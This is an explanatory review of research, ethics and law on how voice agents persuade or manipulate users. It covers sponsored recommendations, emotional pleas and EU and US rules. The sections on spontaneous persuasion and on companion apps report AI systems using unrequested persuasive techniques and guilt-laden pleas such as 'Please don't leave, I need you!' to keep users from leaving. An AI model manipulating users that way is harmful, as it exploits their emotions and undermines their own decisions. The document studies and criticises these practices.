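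Asking permission did affect how people felt. Eleven participants said they preferred the comment that the agent asked permission to give, none said they preferred the unasked one, and nine saw no difference. Six described the unasked comment as intrusive and impolite, and one said "it felt pretty invasive". But the comment given with permission came late, and one participant compared it to an afterthought. An agent that asked permission straight after each choice might avoid both complaints, though the conversation would be longer.

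The wording also changed how people heard the voice. Food Genie used the same synthetic voice throughout, but when it commented on people's food, they rated it as more persuasive and less confident, with confidence falling by more than half a point out of seven. Studies that use confidence ratings to measure vocal delivery may therefore be picking up the effects of wording too.

### What came before the decision

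Conversation can also affect a decision by tiring people before they make it. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025) tested this with 756 people and a text agent. Some people first answered five easy yes-or-no questions. Others also had to work out and remember the features of several imaginary products. For example, a second house had twice as many bedrooms as the first, and a third was half the size. The agent then described a decision with two options.

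The researchers wanted to know whether a harder conversation strengthens status quo bias, people's preference for keeping what they already have. They used three decisions from a questionnaire study by Samuelson and Zeckhauser. For each decision, the agent presented either one of the two options as the current arrangement or both as new. The table combines the results after easy and hard conversations.

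| Option | Chosen when the rival was current | Chosen when neither was current | Chosen when it was current |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend 60% of a safety budget on cars and 40% on roads, instead of half on each | 13% | 26% | 46% |
| Buy a moderate-risk investment instead of a high-risk one | 77% | 83% | 80% |
| Take a job at a prestigious college instead of one with better prospects of a permanent post | 49% | 49% | 60% |

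Calling an option the current arrangement had a large effect on the budget decision. It had no clear effect on the other two decisions, although the difference for the college job was in the expected direction. Most people probably have firmer views about financial risk than about dividing a road-safety budget, which may explain the difference. If so, a shop's agent that says "the same pair as last time?" could influence a customer who hardly cares which headphones she gets, but not one with a firm preference. However, these participants only imagined having a current budget or job, whereas the customer owns the headphones and knows whether she likes them.

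The harder conversation added little. It widened the gap between the last and first percentage columns by about 7 points on average across the three decisions, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 points narrower to 23 points wider. Pilli and Nallur see some support for their prediction in the budget decision, because their confidence interval for the size of the bias excluded zero only after the hard conversation. But the interval for their odds ratio after the easy conversation (1.82 to 20.31) also excludes 1, which would mean no effect, so the bias was clear after both conversations. The hard group also did both tasks, so their conversation was longer as well as harder.

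### First, last and only options

A list on a screen and a list read aloud may favour different items. Readers usually start at the top and can stop when they find something good enough, which gives early items an advantage (a primacy effect). Listeners can't skip ahead, and by the time an agent has described six pairs of headphones, the first is harder to recall than the last, which may give the last pair an advantage (a recency effect). That advantage should shrink if the agent talks about something else before asking for a decision, or if the customer interrupts as soon as she hears a pair she likes.

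Order should matter less when there are only two options. Suppose 10% of listeners take the last option because it is fresh in their minds, and the rest divide evenly among all the options. The last option would get 25% of the choices instead of 17% in a list of six, and 55% instead of 50% in a list of two. The real advantage in a list of two is probably smaller, since almost anyone can remember two options. If only 2% of listeners chose the last option for that reason, it would get 51%, and a researcher who varied the order would need about 19,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

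Experiments that test something else can miss small effects of this kind. In the study that varied the pace of "Accept" and "Decline", the app always named "Accept" last. If being last made people more likely to accept, acceptance would have risen in every group, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect.

An agent can also name a single product instead of listing several. The customer then chooses between buying it, buying nothing and asking for another without knowing how many there are or whether they are better. Suppose a shop stocks five equally good products, and each would get a fifth of the choices if customers split evenly. If the agent names only one and half of all customers accept it, that product is chosen two and a half times as often, a far larger gain than it could expect from coming last in a list.

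*Not-so Easy Listening* gives some reason to expect customers to accept a product when a voice agent names only one. In its voice-shopping experiments, listeners found spoken options hard to compare and often took the recommended one or put off choosing. Naming one product would spare them the comparison and might reduce the delays, but it would also remove the alternatives that could show them that the recommendation was poor. The experiments compared listening with reading, rather than one spoken option with several, so this is a prediction from their explanation. A shop could test it by having its agent name one product to some customers and three to others.

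### One recommendation in four wordings

Suppose the shop wants to sell the Lark, an imaginary pair of headphones that costs $45 and runs for 30 hours. All four versions below give the price and the battery life.

| What the agent says | What differs from the plain version | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd suggest the Lark. It costs $45 and runs for 30 hours." | – | – |
| "Cheap headphones always die when you need them. The Lark costs $45 and runs for 30 hours." | A pessimistic opening | Two donation experiments with opposite tendencies, neither statistically significant |
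| "You had the Lark last time. It costs $45 and runs for 30 hours. The same again?" | It presents the Lark as the current choice | In Pilli and Nallur's experiment, 20 points more for one budget option, with no clear effect on two other decisions |
| "Just to let you know, the pair you've picked runs for eight hours. The Lark costs $45 and runs for 30. Would you like to reconsider?" | It comes unasked, after a choice | More listening again and reconsidering among 30 people ordering food |

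The third version has the best evidence of a direct effect on choices, at least for customers without a strong preference. The fourth would probably get the customer's attention but might annoy her. Also, nobody in the food experiment was steered towards a particular dish.

It is also hard to change the wording without changing the facts. The gloomy version adds a claim about cheap headphones, and the last version adds a rival's battery life. If either version sold more, the shop would not know whether the style, the timing or the extra claim was responsible. To find out, it could give the rival's battery life in all four versions and replace the remark about cheap headphones with a gloomy phrase that makes no claim.

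### Persuasion that nobody asked for

An agent may use persuasive techniques even when its operator has not asked for them. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for such techniques in 6,000 simulated conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each conversation began with a question based on one of 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health or things people wanted explained. A language model played the user, in 15 styles that ranged from curious to argumentative. The researchers told the agent to be as persuasive as possible in some conversations and gave it little instruction in the others.

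Without that instruction, 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one technique from a list of 40. The most common was logical appeal, in 68.9% of replies, followed by framing, in 34.3%. Among 372 popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4% contained a technique and 22.6% a logical appeal. The human writers relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony. In conversations about mental health, 53.1% of the models' replies contained encouragement, compared with 19.6% overall.

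The near-universal figure is less alarming than it sounds, because simply giving reasons when someone asks why the sky is blue may count as a logical appeal. The models' replies also tended to be long, which left more room for a technique than a Reddit comment, which may be a single line. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the labels, and the researchers checked them against the judgements of two people, who agreed well overall but less well on the rarer techniques. Most importantly, no human took part in the simulated conversations, so Poungpeth and colleagues can't say whether any of these techniques changed a decision.

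Models told to persuade used logical appeals in 77.4% of replies, only about eight percentage points more than models without that instruction. Their use of framing was 18 points higher, and they encouraged people to reflect in just 3.7% of replies, compared with about 21%. Because both kinds of agent often give reasons, a customer would struggle to tell them apart by their reasoning. She might have a better chance by noticing how rarely the agent asks what she thinks.

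## When does a persuasive voice become manipulation?

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, but ethicists disagree about what that covers. Three examples illustrate the disagreement. A health app uses a warm voice to remind a patient to take her blood-pressure tablets. A shopping assistant describes several pairs of headphones, using a livelier voice for the pair whose maker has paid for promotion. A companion app, which offers friendship or romance with an AI character, sounds hurt when its user says goodnight. Whether any of these is manipulation depends on which of four accounts one accepts.

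### Choosing a voice that helps

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein point out that the setting in which people choose always affects them. A cafeteria has to put some dishes at eye level and others out of reach, and people tend to take what is closest. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) quotes a definition of a nudge as any feature of the setting that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. The same argument applies to voices. An agent can't speak without some pitch and pace, so a designer who ignores these will still influence listeners, and might as well pick a voice that benefits them.

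In their study of meal choices, Dubiel and colleagues list several proposals of this kind, including voice assistants that encourage people to save energy or behave more sustainably. They also cite evidence that some people would accept an assistant that nudged them out of bad habits. But none of this work examined which qualities of a voice make it a good nudge. Maxim and colleagues' result is discouraging, because a more confident voice did not make people detectably more willing to be screened for cancer.

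The fact that some influence is unavoidable also does not by itself justify deliberate steering. No voice is neutral, but an agent can use the same voice for every option, which will still affect how people feel about the agent but won't favour one pair of headphones over another. A designer who steers people towards a choice has to decide what is good for them, and may be wrong, for example if the patient stopped taking her tablets because they make her dizzy.

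Sunstein accepts that some nudges are manipulative. He considers an influence manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Susser and colleagues reply that the word "sufficiently" leaves the whole moral question unanswered, since someone still has to say how much reflection a designer owes a listener.

### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues identify manipulation by whether people can see how someone is influencing them. They imagine a car dealership whose manager wants her sales team to work late. If she argues that late hours will bring in more commission, or offers overtime pay, she persuades them. If she threatens to fire them, she coerces them, but they still understand what is happening. If she makes the threat without the authority to carry it out, she manipulates them, because they are wrong about the choice they face.

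Even true information and good advice can be used to manipulate someone. Suppose you love martinis but have decided to drink less. Some friends wave a martini in front of you. They are tempting you openly, so you can weigh the offer and resist it. Other friends secretly agree to post articles about alcohol and weight gain where you will see them. The articles may be true, and you already wanted to drink less, but Susser and colleagues think only this second group manipulates you, because you believe you made up your own mind when your friends had planned the result.

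They consider this a real harm even when the benefits outweigh it. In a shorter article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they call the damage to people's autonomy deeper than any financial loss. It can occur even if the person would have made the same choice without the influence. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even though a decorator might choose better. A shop that secretly sways a customer's thinking therefore wrongs her even if she would have bought the sponsored headphones anyway.

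Sunstein has asked what a persuader must reveal, such as whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues say it need not, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. But if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures so that smokers would drink instead, smokers would guess wrong and the influence would be hidden. The sponsored headphones seem to fail this test, since few customers would guess that a manufacturer had paid for the livelier voice.

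A more serious difficulty is that some manipulation seems to happen openly. The philosopher Anne Barnhill counts blatant guilt trips as manipulation. Susser and colleagues disagree, arguing that someone who recognises a guilt trip either can't resist it, in which case it is coercion, or can resist it and gives in for a bad reason. Their argument is hard to reconcile with ordinary experience, since people often complain of manipulation because they can see what the other person is doing.

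The account also requires that someone intends to hide the influence. But a company might test twenty voices on its customers and keep the one that sells most, without anyone knowing why it works. Poungpeth and colleagues found in simulated conversations that language models also use persuasive techniques nobody asked for. A company that knows its customers don't notice the effect, and relies on that, arguably intends to hide it, but a company that never checks whether they notice would not count as manipulating them.

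### False signs of feeling

Another worry is that a voice can express feelings that no one has. Dula, Rosero and Phillips argue in *Identifying Dark Patterns in Social Robot Behavior* (2023) that robots which respond with emotion create a one-sided bond that designers can exploit. According to Dubiel and colleagues, the paper treats voice as part of "dishonest anthropomorphism", the use of an agent's human-likeness to influence people. Leong and Selinger classify its main types in *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019).

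The argument is strongest for vocal delivery. A trembling voice is evidence of distress in a person because it is fairly hard to fake, but a designer can make a synthesiser produce one with a short instruction. Listeners may then comfort, obey or pay the agent in response to a feeling that isn't there.

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) studied what people think of such signals. Each of 498 participants read one of three stories about a robot.

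| What the robot did | How deceptive, 0 to 100 | Approval, −100 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Told an elderly woman that her dead husband was still alive | 62.4 | +22.7 |
| Expressed pain while moving a heavy object with a co-worker | 60.4 | −39.3 |
| Secretly recorded people while working as a housekeeper | 78.3 | −74.6 |

People found the fake pain about as deceptive as the lie about the husband, but they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pain, so their judgement evidently depended on more than whether the signal was false. Those who defended the lie mostly said that it prevented harm or spared the woman's feelings. But there was only one story for each kind of deception, so the gap may reflect these particular plots. People might have approved of a robot that feigned pain to stop a child from kicking it.

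Some ethicists deny that displays of this kind are deceptive. According to the same study, John Danaher and others find them acceptable if the agent uses them consistently and in suitable situations, and if its design gives people accurate expectations of what it can do. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares speaking machines to stage magic. The comparison is helpful because an audience can enjoy an illusion without believing it, and the user of a companion app may enjoy its warm voice in the same way. It doesn't fit an app that uses its voice to keep people from leaving, because magicians don't normally use their tricks for that purpose.

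It is also hard to remove every false signal from a voice. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* suggests that a companion can offer support without saying "I also feel that way sometimes." A designer can easily delete that sentence, but natural intonation nearly always suggests some feeling, and even a flat voice can suggest objectivity. Some human-sounding signals are accurate, however. A pause can signal that the agent really is looking up an order, and a hesitant tone would be accurate if the agent used it only when its answer was likely to be wrong.

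### How the agent persuades, and what happens next

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, separates the way an AI system persuades from the results. It defines rational persuasion as giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as exploiting people's biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to make their decisions worse or less their own. This working definition doesn't require anyone to intend or hide the influence, so it could cover a company that tests twenty voices without knowing why one of them works.

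El-Sayed and colleagues say that manipulation causes process harm because it interferes with how people decide. Any kind of persuasion can cause outcome harm. For example, an agent might give good reasons for serving a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients. El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process partly because outcomes vary from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

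Their paper is about text, but they expect parts of it to apply to voice, and they list prosody among the features that can make a system more persuasive. Simon makes a similar but simpler distinction. In his view, persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation skips that process by deceiving them. A pleasant tone of voice doesn't fit either description, because it isn't a reason and need not deceive anyone.

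El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite the proven benefits of exercise and also shame a client about his body. Such mixtures are unavoidable in speech because every spoken argument has a tone. Mental shortcuts can also be sensible, such as trusting confident speakers when they are usually right. An agent that sounds confident only when it has good evidence therefore helps its listeners, while one that sounds equally confident about everything takes advantage of their trust. Telling the two apart requires checking how often the agent is right when it sounds sure.

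### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | Warm medicine reminder | Livelier voice for the sponsored item | Companion that sounds hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful nudges | Acceptable if the tablets do her good | Wrong unless the item suits the customer | Wrong unless staying helps the user |
| Hidden influence | Acceptable if she can guess why the app sounds warm | Wrong, even if the item is the best buy | Depends on whether the user understands what the plea is for |
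| False signs of feeling | Doubtful if the warmth suggests that someone cares | Wrong, but so is fake enthusiasm for every item | Wrong, even if the user leaves at once |
| Process and harm | Acceptable if she still needs the tablets and the tone doesn't override her judgement | Wrong if the voice exploits a shortcut, and worse if the item is poor value | Wrong, because it uses guilt against her own decision |

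The medicine reminder is the easiest to defend, especially if the patient asked for it and chose the voice. But suppose she has decided to stop taking the tablets, and the app sounds more and more worried as she misses doses. Someone who cares mainly about results might still approve if the tablets are likely to prevent a stroke. Susser and colleagues would ask whether she realises that the app changes its tone to make her give in. If her doctor has cancelled the prescription and nobody has updated the app, even a plain and honest reminder could harm her.

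The disagreement over the headphones is sharpest when the sponsored pair really is the best. The customer gets a good product, so a defender of helpful nudges has little to complain about. On Susser and colleagues' account, the customer can still complain that a payment she didn't know about influenced her thinking. If the agent read out every product description with the same fake enthusiasm, it would no longer steer her towards one product, but the objection to false signs of feeling would remain.

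Susser and colleagues recommend judging practices instead of individual decisions, by asking whether a company tries to conceal its influence, exploits a weakness and targets particular people. They do say that manipulation has taken place only if the influence worked, and the shop might reply that nobody has shown that a livelier voice changes what people buy. But a shop that sells its livelier voice to sponsors presumably expects it to work.

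The evidence about companions is better, although it comes from text. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) said goodbye 200 times to each of six companion apps. In five of them, including Replika and Character.ai, 37.4% of the 1,000 replies contained emotional manipulation, such as guilt or a hint of something the user would miss. A language model wrote the user's side of these conversations, so the rate for real users may differ.

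De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Some received a friendly farewell, and others a plea that ended "Please don't leave, I need you!" People stayed for an average of 15.9 seconds after the farewell and 41.7 seconds after the plea, a difference of 26 seconds (95% confidence interval about 12 to 40). This is a short delay for one conversation, and the participants may not have been in a hurry, since they said goodbye because the experiment told them to. Someone who leaves a companion several times a day, and hears the plea in a voice they are fond of, could lose more time.

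In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of these replies. They found the plea more manipulative than a neutral reply, and their wish to stop using the app was 70.0 out of 100 after the plea, compared with 45.6 after the neutral reply. This counts against the claim that manipulation must be hidden, since people recognised the plea and still called it manipulative. Susser and colleagues could answer that its commercial purpose was still hidden. Many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so they gain when people stay longer. A user who hears a hurt voice may not think of that.

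The most effective reply was much gentler. People stayed for 97.8 seconds when Jessie said, "before you go, I want to say one more thing". Readers still rated this reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but they were no more inclined to give up the app (43.0, compared with 45.6). A company that acted only on complaints would therefore remove the plea but keep the reply that made people stay longest.

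The verdict on the companion might be different if a user in crisis were about to end the conversation. Asking her to stay until someone can help might be justified, and the agent would not need to fake hurt because it could tell her why it was asking. The objection to false signs of feeling also assumes that the software has no feelings to express. If a future system did, sounding hurt would not be a lie, but using the hurt to keep someone from leaving could still be manipulative.

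### Consent and disclosure

People sometimes want an agent to persuade them. El-Sayed and colleagues mention demand for persuasive coaching in education, weight loss and learning new skills. A patient who asks an app to nag her has agreed to influence that might otherwise be intrusive. But agreeing to a goal doesn't mean agreeing to every method. A client who hires a fitness coach hasn't necessarily agreed to body shaming, and the patient hasn't agreed to an app that pretends to be afraid for her.

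People must also be able to withdraw their consent. The companion's user withdraws hers by saying goodnight, which is when the app applies pressure. Whatever she accepted at signup, she has now said she wants to stop.

Disclosure is harder to assess when people don't notice how a voice influences them. A customer learns almost nothing from a line in the terms of service like "our assistant may vary its tone", because she can't connect it with the moment when the voice becomes livelier. The shop could have the agent say, just before the recommendation, that the manufacturer has paid for it and that the agent reads sponsored items in a livelier voice. She would then know enough to satisfy Susser and colleagues, who think that once people understand an influence, they can weigh it along with everything else.

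But knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily weaken it. In the experiments by Van Zant and Berger and by Carrella and colleagues, persuasion still worked after a warning. De Freitas and colleagues' participants knew that Jessie was an AI, but of about 50 who wrote back after the plea, 54% answered politely, and one reassured the chatbot with "You have been more than enough". Telling people that they are talking to a machine does little to stop them from treating it with the courtesy they show other people.

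Disclosure therefore does more to answer the complaint that a company hid something than to protect the customer's decision. That may be enough for people who object mainly to the concealment, but not for those who judge by harm. To reduce the harm, the shop would do better to use the same voice for every product.

### Children, older people and lonely users

Dula and colleagues single out children and older people as groups that emotional robots could exploit. Their argument draws on earlier literature, not on a new experiment. According to an essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, these groups are also likely to be quicker to treat robots as living things, because they may understand less about how the machines work. The essay describes nursing-home patients who treated Paro, a robotic seal, as if it were alive, but adds that a study of Sony's robot dog Aibo found the same tendency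 in everyone.

Little direct evidence shows that older people are easier to sway by voice. Maxim and colleagues studied people aged 45 to 75 but had no younger group for comparison. Their experiment and those by De Freitas and colleagues tested only adults, so they provide no evidence about children.

The moral case for taking special care with groups such as children and people with dementia can rest on what they understand, even without evidence that a voice affects them more. An adult can guess why a shop's assistant sounds keen, but a six-year-old may not know that the shop wants to sell her anything. Someone with dementia may not be able to treat a companion's affection as an enjoyable illusion. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that arguments in terms the listener can't follow aren't rational persuasion. A sentence of disclosure that would be enough for most adults might therefore do nothing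 for these groups.

Another problem is that other people often decide for vulnerable people. Participants in the robot study approved of the lie to the elderly woman about her husband, but nobody asked what a person in her position would want. Approval varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points on the 200-point scale. A family that gives a confused parent a talking companion may be right that comforting falsehoods make her happier, but it may also prefer them because they make her easier to look after.

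A lonely adult can understand what an app is doing and still find it hard to leave. El-Sayed and colleagues cite research by Tam (2015) in which human-like appeals worked especially well on people looking for social connection. The trial by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI linked heavy use with loneliness but did not test persuasion. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), an American digital-rights group, treats false emotional connection as a deceptive design pattern in chatbots.

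These tactics can work without a long relationship. De Freitas and colleagues tested the "one more thing" reply on 1,160 people after either 5 or 15 minutes of conversation, and it kept both groups in the chat for about the same time. Neither conversation resembles months of daily use, and the researchers did not test the plea, which probably depends more on attachment.

A voice agent may also be able to detect when someone is vulnerable. In 2017, an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about identifying moments when teenagers felt "worthless" or "insecure", although Facebook denied that it offered tools for targeting advertisements this way. Facebook's methods relied on posts, pictures and online activity, but a voice agent can also use the sound of a person's voice. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a system that became more persuasive by adapting to users' moods, which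 it detected partly from acoustic cues. Susser and colleagues consider hidden influence most worrying when it is targeted in this way, because the targeting identifies a particular person's weakness at a particular time.

Age checks would not identify lonely adults, and asking people whether they are lonely before they can leave would be intrusive. A companion app can avoid having to identify lonely users by letting everyone leave. Flourish, the sixth app in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its 200 replies included an attempt to make the user stay.

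## Which rules and design safeguards apply to persuasive voices?

A shop needs to know whether it may use a livelier voice for sponsored headphones, even if ethicists can leave open whether doing so is manipulation. The relevant laws mostly regulate deception, consent and harm, and few mention how a voice sounds.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The strictest rule is Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which bans selling or using AI systems that employ certain techniques, but only if the technique distorts people's behaviour, impairs their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

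The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains these conditions in the most detail. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive, but the Act defines none of these terms. Caponecchia (2024), in *Voice-based virtual assistants design and European legislation*, searched other EU laws and two Italian decrees for definitions that would suit voice assistants and found no clear ones. The Commission's guidelines, published a year later, help somewhat. Their examples of subliminal techniques include spoken messages too quiet for people to notice. A customer can hear the livelier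 voice, so it isn't subliminal in that sense, but the guidelines also mention influence whose effects people are unaware of.

The voice fits better under manipulative techniques, which aim to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. The manipulation doesn't have to be intentional. A shop that tested twenty voices and kept the one that sold the most couldn't defend itself just by saying it didn't know why that voice worked. Its defence would be stronger if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

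The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour, which the Commission takes to mean a substantial influence. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone has already bought the wrong headphones, but they need a plausible causal link, which they judge partly on the science. The shop could point out that the best-controlled experiments on vocal delivery found small effects or none. But if its contracts charge sponsors for the livelier voice, a regulator can argue that the whole aim is to change what people buy, and that might outweigh the experiments.

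The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. A customer who hears the price and battery life of every pair knows most of this, but not how the agent might affect their behaviour. The impairment must be appreciable, and regulators normally judge it by the average person in the group that the system targets. A livelier tone alone probably wouldn't be enough if the agent described every pair accurately. The case for impairment would be stronger if the agent also hurried through the rivals' prices.

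The sponsored headphones almost certainly don't meet the last condition, significant harm. A customer who pays $45 for a mediocre pair has lost little and can probably return it. The Commission does count the number of people affected, but it also says that the effect on each individual must be material and significant, so even a million losses of $10 are unlikely to add up to a violation. The answer could be different if the agent used the same voice to sell a risky investment to people who can't afford to lose their savings.

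The ban is better suited to fraud and severe dependence. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a friend or relative in a scam, and a companion app whose human-like speech and emotional cues make users dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. But a companion app can use human-like cues to hold people's interest if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision.

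### Disclosure and consumer law in the EU

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to design conversational systems so that people learn, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems but did not change this date. It gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark synthetic audio and other output in a machine-detectable form. A company that uses an agent to read customers' emotions from their voices must also tell them so. None of these duties would require a shop to disclose that its agent reads sponsored items in a livelier voice.

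The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive poses a greater legal risk to the shop because it has no threshold of significant harm. An authority only has to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision, and the European Commission notes that even accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The directive also forbids traders from hiding paid placement in search results, and the answer to a spoken request for headphones arguably counts as a search result. A shop that complies with the AI Act must still follow these rules. Complying with other laws may also help it under the AI Act, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum.

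The Digital Services Act, another EU law, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, but only on online platforms such as marketplaces and social networks, so it doesn't apply to a shop that sells only its own stock. The ban also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already covers. De Conca (2023), in *The present looks nothing like the Jetsons*, points out that a law can cover a practice without prohibiting it. A platform might argue that consumer law covers its design and permits it, and so escape both laws.

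The planned Digital Fairness Act could close some of these gaps, since the Commission wants it to deal with deceptive and addictive design. The Commission scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text before the act could become law.

### Does the law overlook voice?

De Conca argues that lawmakers wrote most of these rules with paper or screens in mind. Someone shopping by voice can't scroll back, open a rival offer or check for a small "sponsored" label. If an agent recommends an "Amazon's choice" food processor, she writes, the customer can't tell by ear whether the product is popular or someone has paid to promote it. The agent may also present offers from different companies in the same voice, so the customer doesn't know which company each offer comes from.

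The law's general terms already cover misleading presentations, whether people see or hear them. A 2019 amendment to EU consumer law also names voice-operated shopping assistants as a medium with limited space or time. Before a sale through such a medium, the trader must still give the product's main characteristics, the trader's identity, the total price and any right to withdraw, but can supply the remaining details elsewhere.

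De Conca concludes that existing laws give voice users a baseline of protection but need clearer guidance. Leschanowsky and colleagues cite her for a stronger claim, that legal frameworks largely overlook deceptive voice design. Her call for clearer guidance is still partly justified. The Commission's 2025 guidelines include audio examples, but they refer to "visible" disclosure when discussing labels for chatbots and deepfakes. Evidence of deceptive design is also harder to collect for voices than for screens. A screenshot is enough to show that a "reject" button is small and grey, but an investigator who suspects a biased tone needs recordings of several products and some way to compare them.

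De Conca argues that prompts designed to make people talk more, and so share more data, conflict with the GDPR's principle of fairness. This solution may go too far. She admits that a strict reading could leave assistants silent much of the time, because almost any suggestion invites the user to say more.

### Rules in the United States

In February 2024, weeks after robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice reached voters in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Companies therefore generally need a person's consent before calling them with such a voice. In June 2025, the Supreme Court held in another case that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of this law. They could in principle reject the ruling, although a synthetic voice fits the ordinary meaning of "artificial"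 well. Because the ruling concerns consent to calls, it doesn't limit how persuasive the voice may be or protect customers who call a company themselves.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices in any medium. It considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, which could include a hidden payment for a recommendation. Under its endorsement guides, spoken disclosures need a volume, speed and cadence that let ordinary consumers easily hear and understand them, so a shop that rushed through the word "sponsored" would be taking a risk.

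Owens and colleagues imagined a voice agent that quietly gives the phrase for cancelling a membership. Such an agent could also cause legal trouble, because federal law requires online sellers to offer a simple way to stop recurring charges. An appeals court struck down the FTC's more detailed "click-to-cancel" rule in July 2025, but two months later Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

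Several states have added their own rules.

| State law | In force | Main duty | Does it cover a shop's voice agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, bots | July 2019 | Don't deceive people about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote | Online, but probably not by phone |
| Utah, mental-health chatbots | May 2025 | Identify advertisements and disclose sponsors | No |
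| Maine, chatbots in trade | September 2025 | Tell consumers they aren't dealing with a human if they might think they are | Yes, including speech |
| New York, companions | November 2025 | Tell users, aloud or in writing, that they aren't talking to a human, and repeat it every three hours | No |
| California, companions | January 2026 | Disclose the AI if users could mistake it for a person, and remind minors to take breaks | No |
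| Washington, companions | From January 2027 | Don't use manipulative techniques, such as feigned distress at a goodbye, to keep minors engaged | No |

California's companion law also exempts stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. This exempts a speaker that only plays music and sets timers, but may not exempt one with a sympathetic personality and a long memory. Washington's law comes closest to banning companions that sound hurt when a user says goodnight, but this protection covers only minors and the law isn't yet in force. An executive order can't repeal state AI laws, but one issued in December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

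### What the developers' policies cover

Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have prohibited people from using its services to manipulate or deceive others, exploit their vulnerabilities or run political campaigns. OpenAI also tells developers to make clear to listeners that the voice they hear is AI-generated. When it announced advertising in ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that ads would be labelled, kept separate from answers and have no influence on them. If tone counts as part of an answer, that promise would rule out using a livelier voice for sponsors.

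Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lets businesses customise Claude but not turn it against the people it talks to, for instance by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, it should treat that as a warning sign. Google bans deceptive impersonation, and in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it tracks in its most advanced models. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own list five months earlier.

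These policies deal mainly with deception, impersonation and the content of a model's output, and give little guidance on emphasis or pace. They are also hard to enforce when an agent combines products from different companies. In a cascaded system, the language model's developer may see only an accurate description of some headphones, while the shop uses another company's speech software to make that description sound enthusiastic.

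### Design safeguards and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested parts of most of the obvious safeguards, but usually while studying something else.

| Safeguard | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same delivery for every option | Dubiel and colleagues used different voices for two meals; Leschanowsky and colleagues sped up one of two words | Unequal delivery may have changed choices, but the evidence is weak |
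| User control of the voice | No direct test of its effect on persuasion | Unknown |
| Written summary before commitment | Ischen and colleagues added a transcript to a spoken recipe | People recognised more brands, with little change in intention to buy |
| Disclosure of sponsorship | Van Zant and Berger told some listeners that the manufacturer had paid the reviewer | People liked the product less, but the persuading voice seemed to work as well as before |
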